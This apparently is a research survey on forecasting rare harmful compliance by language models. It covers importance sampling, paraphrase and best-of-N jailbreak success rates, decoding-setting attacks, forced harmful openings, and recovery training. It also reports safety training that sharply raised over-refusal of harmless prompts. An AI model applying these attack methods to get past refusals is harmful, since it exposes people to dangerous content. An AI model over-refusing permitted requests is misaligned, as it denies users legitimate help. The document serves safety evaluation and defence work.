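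The weights keep the estimate unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over many runs. The proposal produces an answer x with probability P_proposal(x), and that answer is weighted by P_target(x) / P_proposal(x). Multiplying the two gives P_target(x), so each harmful answer contributes, on average, its probability under the target. The only condition is that the proposal can produce every harmful answer that the target can.

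A single run can still be far off. Suppose the target refuses 99.9% of the time and has only two harmful answers, X at 0.02% and Y at 0.08%, so the true compliance probability is 0.1%. The table compares two proposals.

| Answer | Target | Balanced proposal | Weight | Lopsided proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.9% | 50% | 2.0 | 50% | 2.0 |
| X | 0.02% | 10% | 0.002 | 49.99% | 0.0004 |
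| Y | 0.08% | 40% | 0.002 | 0.01% | 8 |

A sample of 1,000 answers from the balanced proposal contains about 500 harmful ones, each with a weight of 0.002. The estimate is 500 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 0.1%, with a standard error of about 0.003 percentage points. A thousand direct samples would contain about one harmful answer, and the standard error would be about 0.1 percentage points, as large as the probability being estimated.

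The lopsided proposal produces just as many harmful answers, but nearly all of them are X. In about 90% of runs of 1,000 samples, Y never appears and the estimate is about 0.02%, a fifth of the true 0.1%. In most of the other runs, Y appears once, and its weight of 8 raises the estimate to about 0.82%. The estimates still average 0.1% over many runs, but this proposal needs about six times as many samples as direct sampling to reach the same precision.

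The variance is therefore small when harmful answers are common under the proposal and have similar weights. The ideal proposal, which nobody can sample from in practice, would produce only harmful answers, in proportion to their probabilities under the target. Every weight would then equal the compliance probability, so one sample would give the exact result.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that small differences at each token accumulate over a long answer. If the two models' probabilities differ by 1% per token, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 145 over 500 tokens.

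### How accurate the estimates are

Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling matched the estimates from 10,000 direct samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. This reduction does not account for the work of finding a suitable proposal distribution. In separate tests on flattery and invented facts, importance sampling had a greater advantage over direct sampling for flattery, the rarer behavior.

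They also say that the method can estimate probabilities of about 0.01% from 500 samples. Their data cannot confirm this well, because at 0.01% the 10,000 direct samples contain one harmful answer on average. They also left out questions where direct sampling found no harmful answers, so the remaining questions with a true probability of exactly 0.01% would have an average direct estimate of about 0.016%. The comparison is more reliable at 0.1%, where ten harmful answers give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05% to 0.18%.

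Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, obtained less accurate results with the method. They used three StrongREJECT questions and Llama-3.1-8B to compare it with an alternative that samples only from the target. The alternative pauses at intervals, groups the unfinished answers by how they seem to be developing, and writes more continuations for groups with few answers. It adjusts the answers' weights each time to keep the estimate unbiased. Each estimate below averages five runs of 1,024 samples.

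| Question about | 10,000 direct samples | Angell and colleagues' method | Weighted ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 2.23% |
| Hate or harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 3.19% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.31% |

The errors of Angell and colleagues' method range from 31% to 129%. These errors may come more from a poorly chosen proposal than from a flaw in importance sampling, because the proposal in this test barely made harmful answers more common. On the disinformation question, 2.34% of its answers were harmful, slightly fewer than the target's own 2.59%. These probabilities are also high enough to estimate without a special method. Direct sampling with the same total of 5,120 answers would have standard errors of about 9%, 7% and 28% of the true values. It would do at least as well as the weighted ensemble on the first two questions and about equally well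 on the third.

Yang and colleagues tested importance sampling on much rarer events, with probabilities as low as one in a billion, and had an independent reference value for each. They used GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the rarest events involved particular tokens appearing. This shows that the approach can work at such low probabilities, but harmful answers are harder to define and take many more forms.

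### Twenty-five paraphrases per question

Angell and colleagues next asked Grok-3, a model from xAI, to paraphrase each question 25 times. It refused to paraphrase four questions related to biosecurity, which left 309 questions and 7,725 paraphrases. The researchers requested ordinary rewording, not wording that would get past a refusal.

Many paraphrases changed the estimated compliance probability by several orders of magnitude. The figures for one question, about spreading prejudice, are typical of the examples they give:

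| Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000013% | 28% |
| Phi-4 | 0.000093% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02% | 45% |

The two lowest estimates are far too small to check with 10,000 direct samples. But even if Llama's true probability for the original wording were 0.03%, the paraphrase would have raised it about 900-fold.

Direct sampling confirmed the overall pattern. For 100 of the questions, the researchers drew 100 new answers to the original wording and 100 to the paraphrase with the highest estimate. The table shows the share of questions with at least one harmful answer.

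| Model | Original wording | Most harmful paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

For Llama and Qwen, 100 tries with the most harmful paraphrase exposed about the same share of questions as 10,000 tries with the original wording. A user would not know in advance which of the 25 paraphrases was the most harmful, so these figures describe the worst case rather than a typical rewording.

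The worst wording still affects the average. If one wording in 25 has a 28% compliance probability and the others have almost none, people who choose among the wordings at random will get a harmful answer about 1.1% of the time. An estimate for a single wording could miss this risk entirely. Angell and colleagues then use the paraphrase results to forecast the worst case among unseen questions.

Some of the published paraphrases leave out a detail of the original question or use milder words, which may explain part of the change, although most keep the same meaning. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports a more tightly controlled experiment on harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse. Replacing one alarming word with a neutral synonym lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models, while replacing an unimportant word changed it by 2 points at most. Individual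 words can therefore affect a refusal even when the meaning stays the same, at least for harmless prompts.

Greedy decoding hides most of these changes. In the worked example from the first section, the refusing option leads by 4 and compliance has a probability of 1.8%, which would fall to 0.03% with a lead of 8. A rewording that cut the lead from 8 to 4 would make compliance more than 50 times as likely, but the greedy answer would be a refusal both times.

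### GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o with altered prompts

Commercial models show some of the same sensitivity. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) started with 66 prompts that GPT-4.1 refused and 65 that GPT-4o refused, mostly requests related to malware. Heverin wrote 25 variants of each prompt and labeled the answers by hand.

| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Variants refused | 94.7% | 95.6% |
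| Partial answers | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Full compliance | 3.6% | 3.4% |
| Original prompts with at least one variant not refused | 31.8% | 27.7% |

The failures were concentrated in a minority of prompts. For 31.8% of prompts, GPT-4.1 failed to refuse at least one variant. If every prompt had carried the same risk, that share would have been about 74%.

These results are weaker evidence about rewording than the paraphrase experiment, because many of Heverin's variants change the request. Some ask for a conceptual description instead of working instructions, and others add safety limits. A model could reasonably answer such a variant after refusing the original. The study also lacks a control that repeats each unchanged prompt 25 times, so some of the failures may come from random sampling alone.

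Heverin concludes that the type of content requested matters more than the phrasing. GPT-4.1 refused 76.0% of variants asking for ransomware text, such as ransom notes, 90.7% of those asking for keylogger code, and all of those asking for other malware code. The style of the variant had only a small effect (a Cramér's V of 0.088 on a scale from 0 to 1). However, the ransomware percentage could come from variants of just one original prompt, and the keylogger percentage from variants of as few as three, so the difference between content types may reflect only a handful of prompts.

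### Judge errors when harmful answers are rare

False alarms by the judge are the most serious problem for Angell and colleagues' counts. Even if the model never complied, a judge that wrongly marked one refusal in 10,000 as harmful would flag at least one of the 10,000 answers for about 63% of questions, which is almost exactly the share reported for Qwen2.5-7B.

The Olmo result suggests that the judge does better than that, at least on Olmo's answers. Only 17.9% of questions had any answer marked harmful, so even if every one of those marks was a mistake, and the mistakes were spread evenly over the questions, the false-alarm rate would be about 2 in 100,000. The rate could be higher for a model whose refusals are worded differently.

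*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives more reason for concern. People reviewed 6,642 answers that the same StrongREJECT judge had scored above 0.5. They considered 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so only 22% of the judge's positives were correct. (The paper's text swaps the two percentages, but its observation that more harmful ratings were less common supports the 22%.) Most of the attacks behind these answers altered the prompt, and Angell and colleagues used a stricter threshold, so the figure does not apply directly to their results. But it does mean that one positive among thousands of answers is weak evidence of real compliance. The researchers recommend collecting several positives per question.

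False alarms also inflate estimates of low average rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects for this by measuring the judge's error rates on answers that people have labeled. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give the correction as

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

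which rearranges the formula from Chouldechova and colleagues given earlier (FPR is the judge's false-alarm rate and TPR the share of harmful answers it catches).

The correction is hard to apply to very rare answers, because it requires an equally precise estimate of the FPR. By the rule of three, showing that the FPR is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 harmless answers with no false alarms. Souly and colleagues had human scores for 1,361 answers. Their judge ranked 17 jailbreak methods in nearly the same order as people, but among answers that people scored above zero, its scores were off by 0.24 on average. An error that large can easily move an answer across the 0.75 threshold.

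Importance sampling can magnify the error from misjudging a refusal as a harmful answer. In the earlier example, a refusal has a weight of about 2 and a real harmful answer has a weight of 0.002, so misjudging a single refusal among 1,000 samples would add 0.2 percentage points to an estimate that should be 0.1%.

But rare mistakes by the judge cannot explain the largest effects of rewording. For errors alone to produce a rise to 28%, the judge would have to mislabel more than a quarter of the answers to one paraphrase. So the evidence that wording matters is stronger than the evidence for any particular probability near 0.01%.

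### Closed models, larger models and reasoning

Angell and colleagues' method needs the model's weights, both to make the proposal and to compute the probability of each answer. Developers can use it on their own models, but outside researchers cannot use it on a model they can reach only through a company's service. The weighted ensemble that Liu and colleagues tested does not use the proposal, but it still reads the model's internal activations.

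An evaluator without access to the weights can at least choose which prompts to sample more. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* used the text of prompts that had failed in five tries to predict which of the others would fail in a separate run of 150 tries. For Qwen 2.5, 16.0% of the prompts that had not failed in the first five tries failed in the longer run, compared with 40.8% of the tenth with the highest predicted risk. Sampling the high-risk prompts first finds more failures with the same number of samples but does not estimate their probability.

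The five models in the 10,000-sample test have between 1 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Size alone does not determine the result, since Olmo-3-7B had a much smaller harmful tail than Llama-3.1-8B. None of the five reasoned before answering, and each test consisted of a single question and answer. Angell and colleagues propose extending the method to reasoning models by computing the weight over the reasoning and the answer together. But reasoning can run to thousands of tokens, so small differences between the target and the proposal would accumulate over a much longer sequence.

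## Predicting failures over many attempts and many users

An evaluator who has estimated compliance probabilities for a sample of prompts may want to predict how many of those prompts would eventually get a compliant answer if people kept repeating them. A developer may want to predict how likely the model is to comply with the riskiest of the millions of untested prompts that users will send. Both predictions depend on how compliance probabilities vary between prompts, so knowing the average is not enough.

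### Why the average misleads

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of complying with each prompt in a set on any try. After 100 independent tries per prompt, about 87% of the prompts (1 − 0.98^100) will have received at least one compliant answer.

Now suppose the average is still 2%, but the prompts differ. Statisticians often describe varying probabilities with a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. It gives each compliance probability p a density proportional to

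p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1)

The mean is α / (α + β), so with α = 0.2 and β = 9.8 it is 2%. In this distribution, about 43% of prompts have a compliance probability below 0.1%, and 24% are above the mean.

The share of prompts that resist all N tries is the average of (1 − p)^N over the distribution. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) gives this average as a product of N fractions. The first is β / (α + β), and each later one adds 1 to the top and bottom of the one before. For 100 tries:

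9.8/10 × 10.8/11 × 11.8/12 × … × 108.8/109 = 0.61

About 61% of prompts produce no compliant answer in 100 tries, so 39% produce at least one. If every prompt had the same 2% chance of success on each try, 87% would. The first try succeeds 2% of the time, but after 99 failures the 100th succeeds only 0.18% of the time, because a prompt that has failed that often is probably one of the resistant ones.

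| Tries per prompt | Prompts with a compliant answer, all at 2% | Prompts with a compliant answer, Beta(0.2, 9.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 13% |
| 100 | 87% | 39% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 61% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 75% |

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) attributes this to Jensen's inequality. When prompts have different probabilities of success, using the average can overstate the chance of success over repeated tries. But the average gives the right answer if every try uses a new, randomly chosen prompt. If 100 users each send a different prompt once, the chance that at least one gets a compliant answer is 87% in both cases.

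### The Beta model of repeated attempts

Earlier research on jailbreaks found that models eventually answer more and more harmful requests as the number of attempts grows. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, built a model of that growth on three assumptions:

- Each harmful request has a fixed probability that one attempt succeeds.
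- Attempts at the same request are independent.
- Across requests, the probabilities follow a Beta distribution.

In each attempt, a program rewords the request, the model answers it, and a judge labels the answer. The success probability therefore depends on both the rewording and random sampling.

Under these assumptions, the exact share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is

Γ(α + β) / Γ(β) × Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)

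The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole, and the formula equals the product of fractions above. As N grows, the second ratio approaches N^(−α), which leaves

unbroken share ≈ C × N^(−α), with C = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)

In the example, C is about 1.57, and the approximation gives 62% unbroken after 100 attempts, close to the exact 61%.

The parameter α reflects how many requests have a success probability near zero. After N attempts, the share of requests still unbroken is roughly the share with a success probability below 1/N, because most requests well above that threshold have succeeded at least once and most well below it have not. In a Beta distribution, this share shrinks in proportion to (1/N)^α. Multiplying the number of attempts by ten leaves 63% of the unbroken requests still unbroken if α is 0.2, but only 10% if α is 1. A small α means that the unbroken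 share falls slowly, although the relationship is reversed in one passage of the study.

For any single request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts increase. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that the slower power law appears only in the average across prompts, and only if enough prompts have a probability of success per attempt near zero. The safety-trained Llama 3 8B did not have enough such prompts, and its results did not follow a power law.

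### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng and colleagues tested the model on 159 HarmBench requests, using all 12 combinations of three automated jailbreak programs, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. For each combination, they collected 10,000 attempts per request as a reference. They then sampled 100 of those attempts per request to predict the share of requests that would be jailbroken within 1,000 attempts.

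A simple forecast treats each request's observed success rate as its true probability. This gives a request with no successes in 100 attempts a probability of zero, so the forecast never lets it break. Feng and colleagues instead find the α and β that best explain the success counts of all the requests together. They then extrapolate from the share still unbroken after the n attempts they observed:

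unbroken after N = (unbroken after n) × (n / N)^α

In the Beta(0.2, 9.8) example, 61.2% of prompts have produced no failures after 100 tries. The formula predicts that this falls to 38.6% after 1,000 tries, and the exact figure is 39.2%.

On the real data, the Beta method's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple forecast. Its largest error was about six points, when it predicted that 82.5% of requests would yield and 88.6% did. Six of the 12 combinations were easy to predict because more than 97% of requests yielded within 1,000 attempts. In the other six, the average error was 2.5 points for the Beta method and 17.3 for the simple forecast.

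Errors that look small in percentage points can also be large relative to the few requests that remain unbroken. In one combination, the method predicted that 96.4% of requests would be broken, but the true figure was 98.7%. It therefore predicted that 3.6% would remain unbroken, nearly three times the actual 1.3%.

The method can also estimate how many attempts it takes to break 95% of requests. Using 200 attempts per request, it predicted 466, 382 and 197 in three cases where the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

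The Beta distribution fitted the data acceptably in nine of the 12 combinations. It also implies that every request will eventually succeed if repeated enough times, because it assumes that no request has exactly zero probability of success. Feng and colleagues suggest adding a share of requests that never succeed, so that the success rate levels off below 100%. That share is hard to estimate from 100 attempts, since a request with a 0.01% chance of success per attempt would nearly always fail all 100 times too.

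### Whether the exponent stays fixed

Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, possibly because the exponent α rises with the number of attempts, as Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment*. In tests on 400 AdvBench prompts, the measured exponent for one small Qwen model rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred. Biroli's model replaces the Beta distribution with a log-normal one, in which the logarithm of the success probability roughly follows a bell curve. This distribution has fewer prompts with success probabilities extremely close to zero, so the unbroken share falls faster and faster on a logarithmic scale.

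In most of the tests, Biroli added random noise to the numbers that represent a prompt's text inside the model, rather than rewording the prompt. Biroli fitted both distributions to data from up to 100 of these noisy versions per prompt, then predicted the share of prompts still unbroken after up to 10,000 attempts, each with a new version. For two Qwen models, the log-normal forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.2, and the Beta forecasts by factors of 1.7 and 1.9. For the smaller model, the two were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. The gap appeared only when fewer than one prompt in a thousand remained unbroken, a share too small to measure directly with 400 prompts.

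Biroli's forecast also needed far more data. It used 300 answers to each of 100 noisy versions of each prompt, 30,000 in total, to predict the outcome of 10,000 attempts. The Beta method remains useful when an evaluator can run only 100 attempts per request and wants to predict the outcome of about ten times as many.

### Forecasting the worst query among many users

When people keep retrying a fixed set of requests, the number that have never succeeded depends on the most resistant ones. Much of the risk from many users sending different queries comes from the least resistant queries, which a small evaluation may not include. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that fails thousands of times in testing but works after a million attempts in real use.

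Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a method at Anthropic for predicting such failures. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled answer shows a given behavior. If the behavior is compliance with a harmful request, this is the compliance probability. They use it to define three measures of risk for n queries with elicitation probabilities p_1 to p_n:

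- Worst-query risk is the largest of the n probabilities.
- Behavior frequency is the share of queries whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if each query gets one answer: 1 − (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n).

Suppose 999 queries each have a probability of 0.01% and one has 60%. The worst-query risk is 60%, the behavior frequency at a threshold of 50% is 0.1%, and the aggregate risk is about 64%. With 100,000 queries at 0.01% each, the worst-query risk would be only 0.01%, but the aggregate risk would exceed 99.9%.

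### Extending the tail with extreme value theory

To forecast all three measures, Jones and colleagues estimate the probability so high that only one query in n exceeds it, where n may be much larger than the evaluation set. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest of many random draws. Under fairly general conditions, the suitably rescaled distribution of the maximum approaches one of three forms as the number of draws grows. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel form.

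The forecast takes five steps:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). A higher probability gives a higher score, and the scores can take any value.
2. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale s, S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−e), where e = exp(−(ψ − μ)/s).
3. For high scores, e is small and 1 − exp(−e) is close to e. Taking logarithms gives log S(ψ) ≈ −ψ/s + μ/s. This is a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative slope a.
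4. Estimate a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set.
5. One query in n exceeds the score Q at which S(Q) = 1/n. Solving −log n = aQ + b gives Q = −(log n + b)/a, and the forecast probability is exp(−exp(−Q)).

Jones and colleagues print the formula for Q with the sign of b reversed. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give the correct version in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*.

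For example, suppose the fitted line implies that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01% and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. The values of −log p are 9.21 and 6.91, so making the query ten times rarer multiplies −log p by 3/4. Two more tenfold steps reduce it to 3.89. The line therefore predicts that one query in 100,000 has a probability above about 2%, twenty times the highest level seen in the evaluation.

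Theory does not guarantee that the line stays straight that far. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the maximum of normally distributed scores also tends towards a Gumbel distribution, even though the tail of a normal distribution curves. Jones and colleagues justify the Gumbel form partly by analogy with the regular way models improve with more training, so the straight line needs to be checked against data.

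### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, on misuse, a model wrote 100,000 queries seeking dangerous technical information on each of several topics. Jones and colleagues tested two Claude models and their base versions, using evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. To save compute, they calculated the probability that each tested model would write one particular harmful sentence, rather than sampling full answers.

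For worst-query risk, the Gumbel method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores, had an average error of 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. The log-normal method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4, or a factor of about 250. The Gumbel method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases and the log-normal method in 72%.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the worst-query misuse tests, 72% were. Since the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders on average. The average absolute error was below two percentage points, so these large misses mostly involved tiny probabilities.

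The worst of n queries exceeds the one-in-n threshold about 63% of the time, so even a perfect estimate of that threshold would be too low that often, rather than half the time, as Jones and colleagues say an unbiased method should be. The method underestimated in only 34% of cases, which suggests that its forecasts tend to be too high. Schwarzer and Niekum attribute part of this to how the method estimates the rarity of the highest evaluation scores.

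The table gives the average logarithmic error in each setting. A dash means there was too little data to use the log-normal method.

| Forecast | What the probability measured | Gumbel | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, misuse | one set sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency, misuse | one keyword within the sentence | 0.80 | 3.66 |
| Aggregate risk, misuse | one set sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
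| Worst-query risk, misuse, sampled answers | keyword anywhere in the answer | 0.17 | – |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choices | choosing the misaligned option | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The last row comes from multiple-choice questions about topics such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where the system prompt varied instead of the request.

The sampled-answer test is the closest to measuring compliance. Jones and colleagues drew 100 or 500 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku. When no evaluation query had a probability above 50% but a later one did, the method predicted this 75% of the time. The test covered at most 10,000 queries, so it provides little evidence about a service that receives billions.

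Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast from their estimates for the 7,725 paraphrased questions. They used 30% of the paraphrases to predict the chance that at least one of n unseen queries would exceed a given compliance probability, and the predictions closely matched the results for the other 70%. However, they appear to have split the paraphrases at random. If so, nearly every "unseen" query was a rewording of a question in the evaluation set, which is much easier to predict than a query on a new topic.

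### When users and their queries change

Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation queries and later queries come from the same population. Even when they do, a small evaluation can miss a rare but risky kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum show this with a game in which a model must keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were especially effective at extracting it. A set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one. When the small set contained none, the line fitted to it described only the ordinary prompts and forecast too low a risk.

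They found the same direction of error on real user prompts marked as toxic. For all 11 models they tested, the forecast underestimated the highest probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word. The tendency to overestimate in the Claude tests is therefore not a dependable safety margin.

A change in the population can add to the forecast error. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the evaluation prompts only from the mildest group in the password game and the later prompts from the other groups, the squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also prove that, with enough queries, two populations that are almost identical by common statistical measures can still differ by any amount in their worst queries.

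The proposed remedy is to train the model so that its highest-risk scores follow a straight line. This reduced the squared error about 60-fold in the password game. But without a safeguard, the training made the model riskier, raising the highest probability of a leak from about 11% to over 50%. The published method includes a safeguard that blocks updates that would improve the forecast by increasing a risk score.

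### Correlated attempts and people who adapt

Repeated attempts are less informative when they use the same wording. In the earlier example, only one wording in 25 ever works, and it gets a compliant answer 28% of the time. People who choose a new wording at random for each of ten tries have an 11% chance of getting at least one compliant answer. People who choose one wording at random and repeat it ten times have only a 4% chance, because they have probably picked one that never works. A forecast must therefore specify whether the attempts repeat a wording or change it.

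The Beta model does not account for people who use each refusal to improve their next attempt. In the model, a long run of failures suggests that the request is resistant, so the next attempt becomes less likely to succeed. For these people, the chance may rise instead. Biroli excludes such attacks from the log-normal model, and Jones and colleagues did not test them. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast with live queries after release, which would reveal some changes in behavior, but only after those changes had begun.

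### Stand-in measures of harm

A forecast can predict its chosen measure well and still misjudge how often a model gives harmful answers. The probability of one specific sentence excludes other wordings of the same information, so it may be far below the probability of a harmful answer. A keyword search catches more wordings but can also count harmless answers. Angell and colleagues present their importance-sampling estimates as a replacement for such hand-made measures, but these estimates still depend on a judge model.

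In Biroli's results, one judge flagged 4.4% of answers as unsafe, while another flagged 0.3% of the same answers. A person who could not see the judges' labels checked flagged answers from one model and found that 14% of the first judge's flags were harmful, compared with 79% of the second judge's. Biroli's method predicted the unbroken share about equally well with either judge's labels. An accurate forecast is therefore not evidence that the labels are right, and a developer would need to check a sample of the flagged answers by hand before treating the forecast as a rate of harm.

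## Training models to refuse under any decoding setting

Refusal-gated decoding works only if whoever runs the model uses it. Anyone running an open-weight model can leave it out, so these models need to refuse reliably without it.

In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) found that changing the decoding settings alone weakened refusals in the open-weight models of the time. They proposed generation-aware alignment, which trains a model on answers collected under many decoding settings. The training data then covers more of the failures that unusual settings can produce but default settings rarely do.

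Qi and colleagues later used the same attack to test a different training method. For each harmful request, the attacker tries 20 temperatures from 0.05 to 1, nine top-k values from 1 to 500 and 20 top-p values from 0.05 to 1. An automatic scorer then picks the most harmful answer. If only one setting changes at a time, the attacker gets 49 answers per request, so repeated tries also help the attack.

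### Safety training that changes only the first tokens

Qi and colleagues attribute the weakness to "shallow safety alignment", meaning that safety training mainly alters the first few tokens of an answer. To measure this, they gave safety-trained models and their base versions the same partly written harmful answers and compared the predictions for the next token. Their measure was the KL divergence:

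Σ_v P_trained(v) × log(P_trained(v) / P_base(v))

The divergence between the safety-trained model's predictions and the base model's is zero when both give every token the same probability, and it grows as their predictions differ. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, it was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer has begun, the safety-trained model therefore continues it much as the base model would.

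Such a model can still look safe, because the chance of a harmful answer is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

Suppose a model starts its response with a harmful opening 2% of the time and continues harmfully in half of those cases. It then produces a harmful response 1% of the time. If a new decoding setting raises the probability of a harmful opening to 10%, the rate of harmful responses rises to 5%. Shallow training does not make the model less likely to continue harmfully after such an opening.

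### Training on answers that recover

Qi and colleagues designed a training method that lowers the second factor. Each example combines a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and a refusal r. The answer might begin with the first step of the instructions and then switch abruptly to "I cannot fulfill your request." They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to minimize

0.2 × E[−log P(r | x, first k tokens of h)] + 0.8 × E[−log P(y′ | x′)]

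E is an average over training examples. The first term trains the model to refuse after k harmful tokens. Half the time k is zero, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The second term trains the model on harmless instructions x′ paired with the original model's answers y′, so that it keeps answering them as before. The safety data contained 256 examples, and training took about 160 updates.

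| Attack | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer forced | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens forced | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Varied decoding, 330 harmful instructions | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied decoding, MaliciousInstruct prompts | 84.3% | 1.0% |

In the varied-decoding rows, a request counts as a failure if even one of its 49 answers is harmful, so a failure rate of 54.9% implies only that at least 1.1% of all answers were harmful, and 11.3% implies at least 0.23%. After training, the attack still worked on about one request in nine. The test covered temperatures only up to T = 1, and newer models lose more of their refusals at T = 2.

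The model recovers best from harmful openings no longer than those it trained on. When Qi and colleagues limited the training openings to five tokens, forcing the model to start its answer with 40 harmful tokens still produced harmful answers 41.8% of the time. Recovery training was also less effective against requests disguised as computer code, which still succeeded 53.5% of the time, down from 82.5%.

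The model's usefulness changed little. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, its win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Its scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, math and coding changed by at most 1.3 points. None of these tests measures over-refusal, which is refusing harmless requests that look dangerous. The harmless training examples were general instructions rather than requests of this kind, so the model could have become more likely to refuse such requests without any effect on these scores.

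### Later methods and over-refusal

Other researchers have tried to extend safety beyond the start of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares training in stages with standard direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Across three models, the staged method suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as standard DPO in total, and 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) instead takes a partly written answer and inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. The model's activations at those tokens distinguish harmful from harmless text much more clearly than its activations at ordinary tokens.

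*ShallowDefend* trains the model to write an explicit decision before its reply, and it does measure over-refusal. In one version, a simple rule rewards the model for deciding "refuse" in a harmful conversation or "comply" in a harmless one. The table compares the original models with the trained ones. The safety figures average five benchmarks of harmful requests, mostly spread over several turns. XSB is a second over-refusal benchmark.

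| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 59.9% → 90.4% | 46.1% → 93.4% |
| Over-refusal, XSTest | 10.0% → 20.4% | 7.2% → 26.4% |
| Over-refusal, XSB | 30.0% → 54.4% | 15.6% → 56.8% |

Over-refusal rose sharply even though half the training conversations were harmless. Training a model to decide whether a request is safe before it starts reasoning does not necessarily make it robust to sampling. The two reasoning models trained this way in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* still became less safe at higher temperatures.

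### Why average rewards barely affect rare answers

Angell and colleagues needed thousands of samples per question to find many of the harmful answers they counted. Reinforcement learning usually samples far fewer. With 16 samples per prompt, a one-in-a-thousand answer appears in only

1 − 0.999^16 ≈ 1.6%

of groups. The other 98.4% contain no such answer to penalize. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, explain that training directly lowers an answer's probability only when it samples that answer. Otherwise the probability falls only indirectly, when other answers gain probability or when the model generalizes from similar bad answers.

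The pressure also weakens as training succeeds. Suppose a refusal earns a reward of 1 and a compliant answer earns 0, so the average reward is 1 − p, where p is the compliance probability. If z is the model's score for the complying option, the softmax formula gives

d(average reward)/dz = −p(1 − p)

The size of this slope is 0.25 at p = 50% but only about 0.001 at p = 0.1%, so the average update against compliance is 250 times smaller. With a fixed learning rate, each halving of a small p takes about twice as many updates as the one before.

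Preference training with DPO usually uses a fixed set of answer pairs, so it does not directly train the model against kinds of failure that are missing from the set.

### Training on the worst answers

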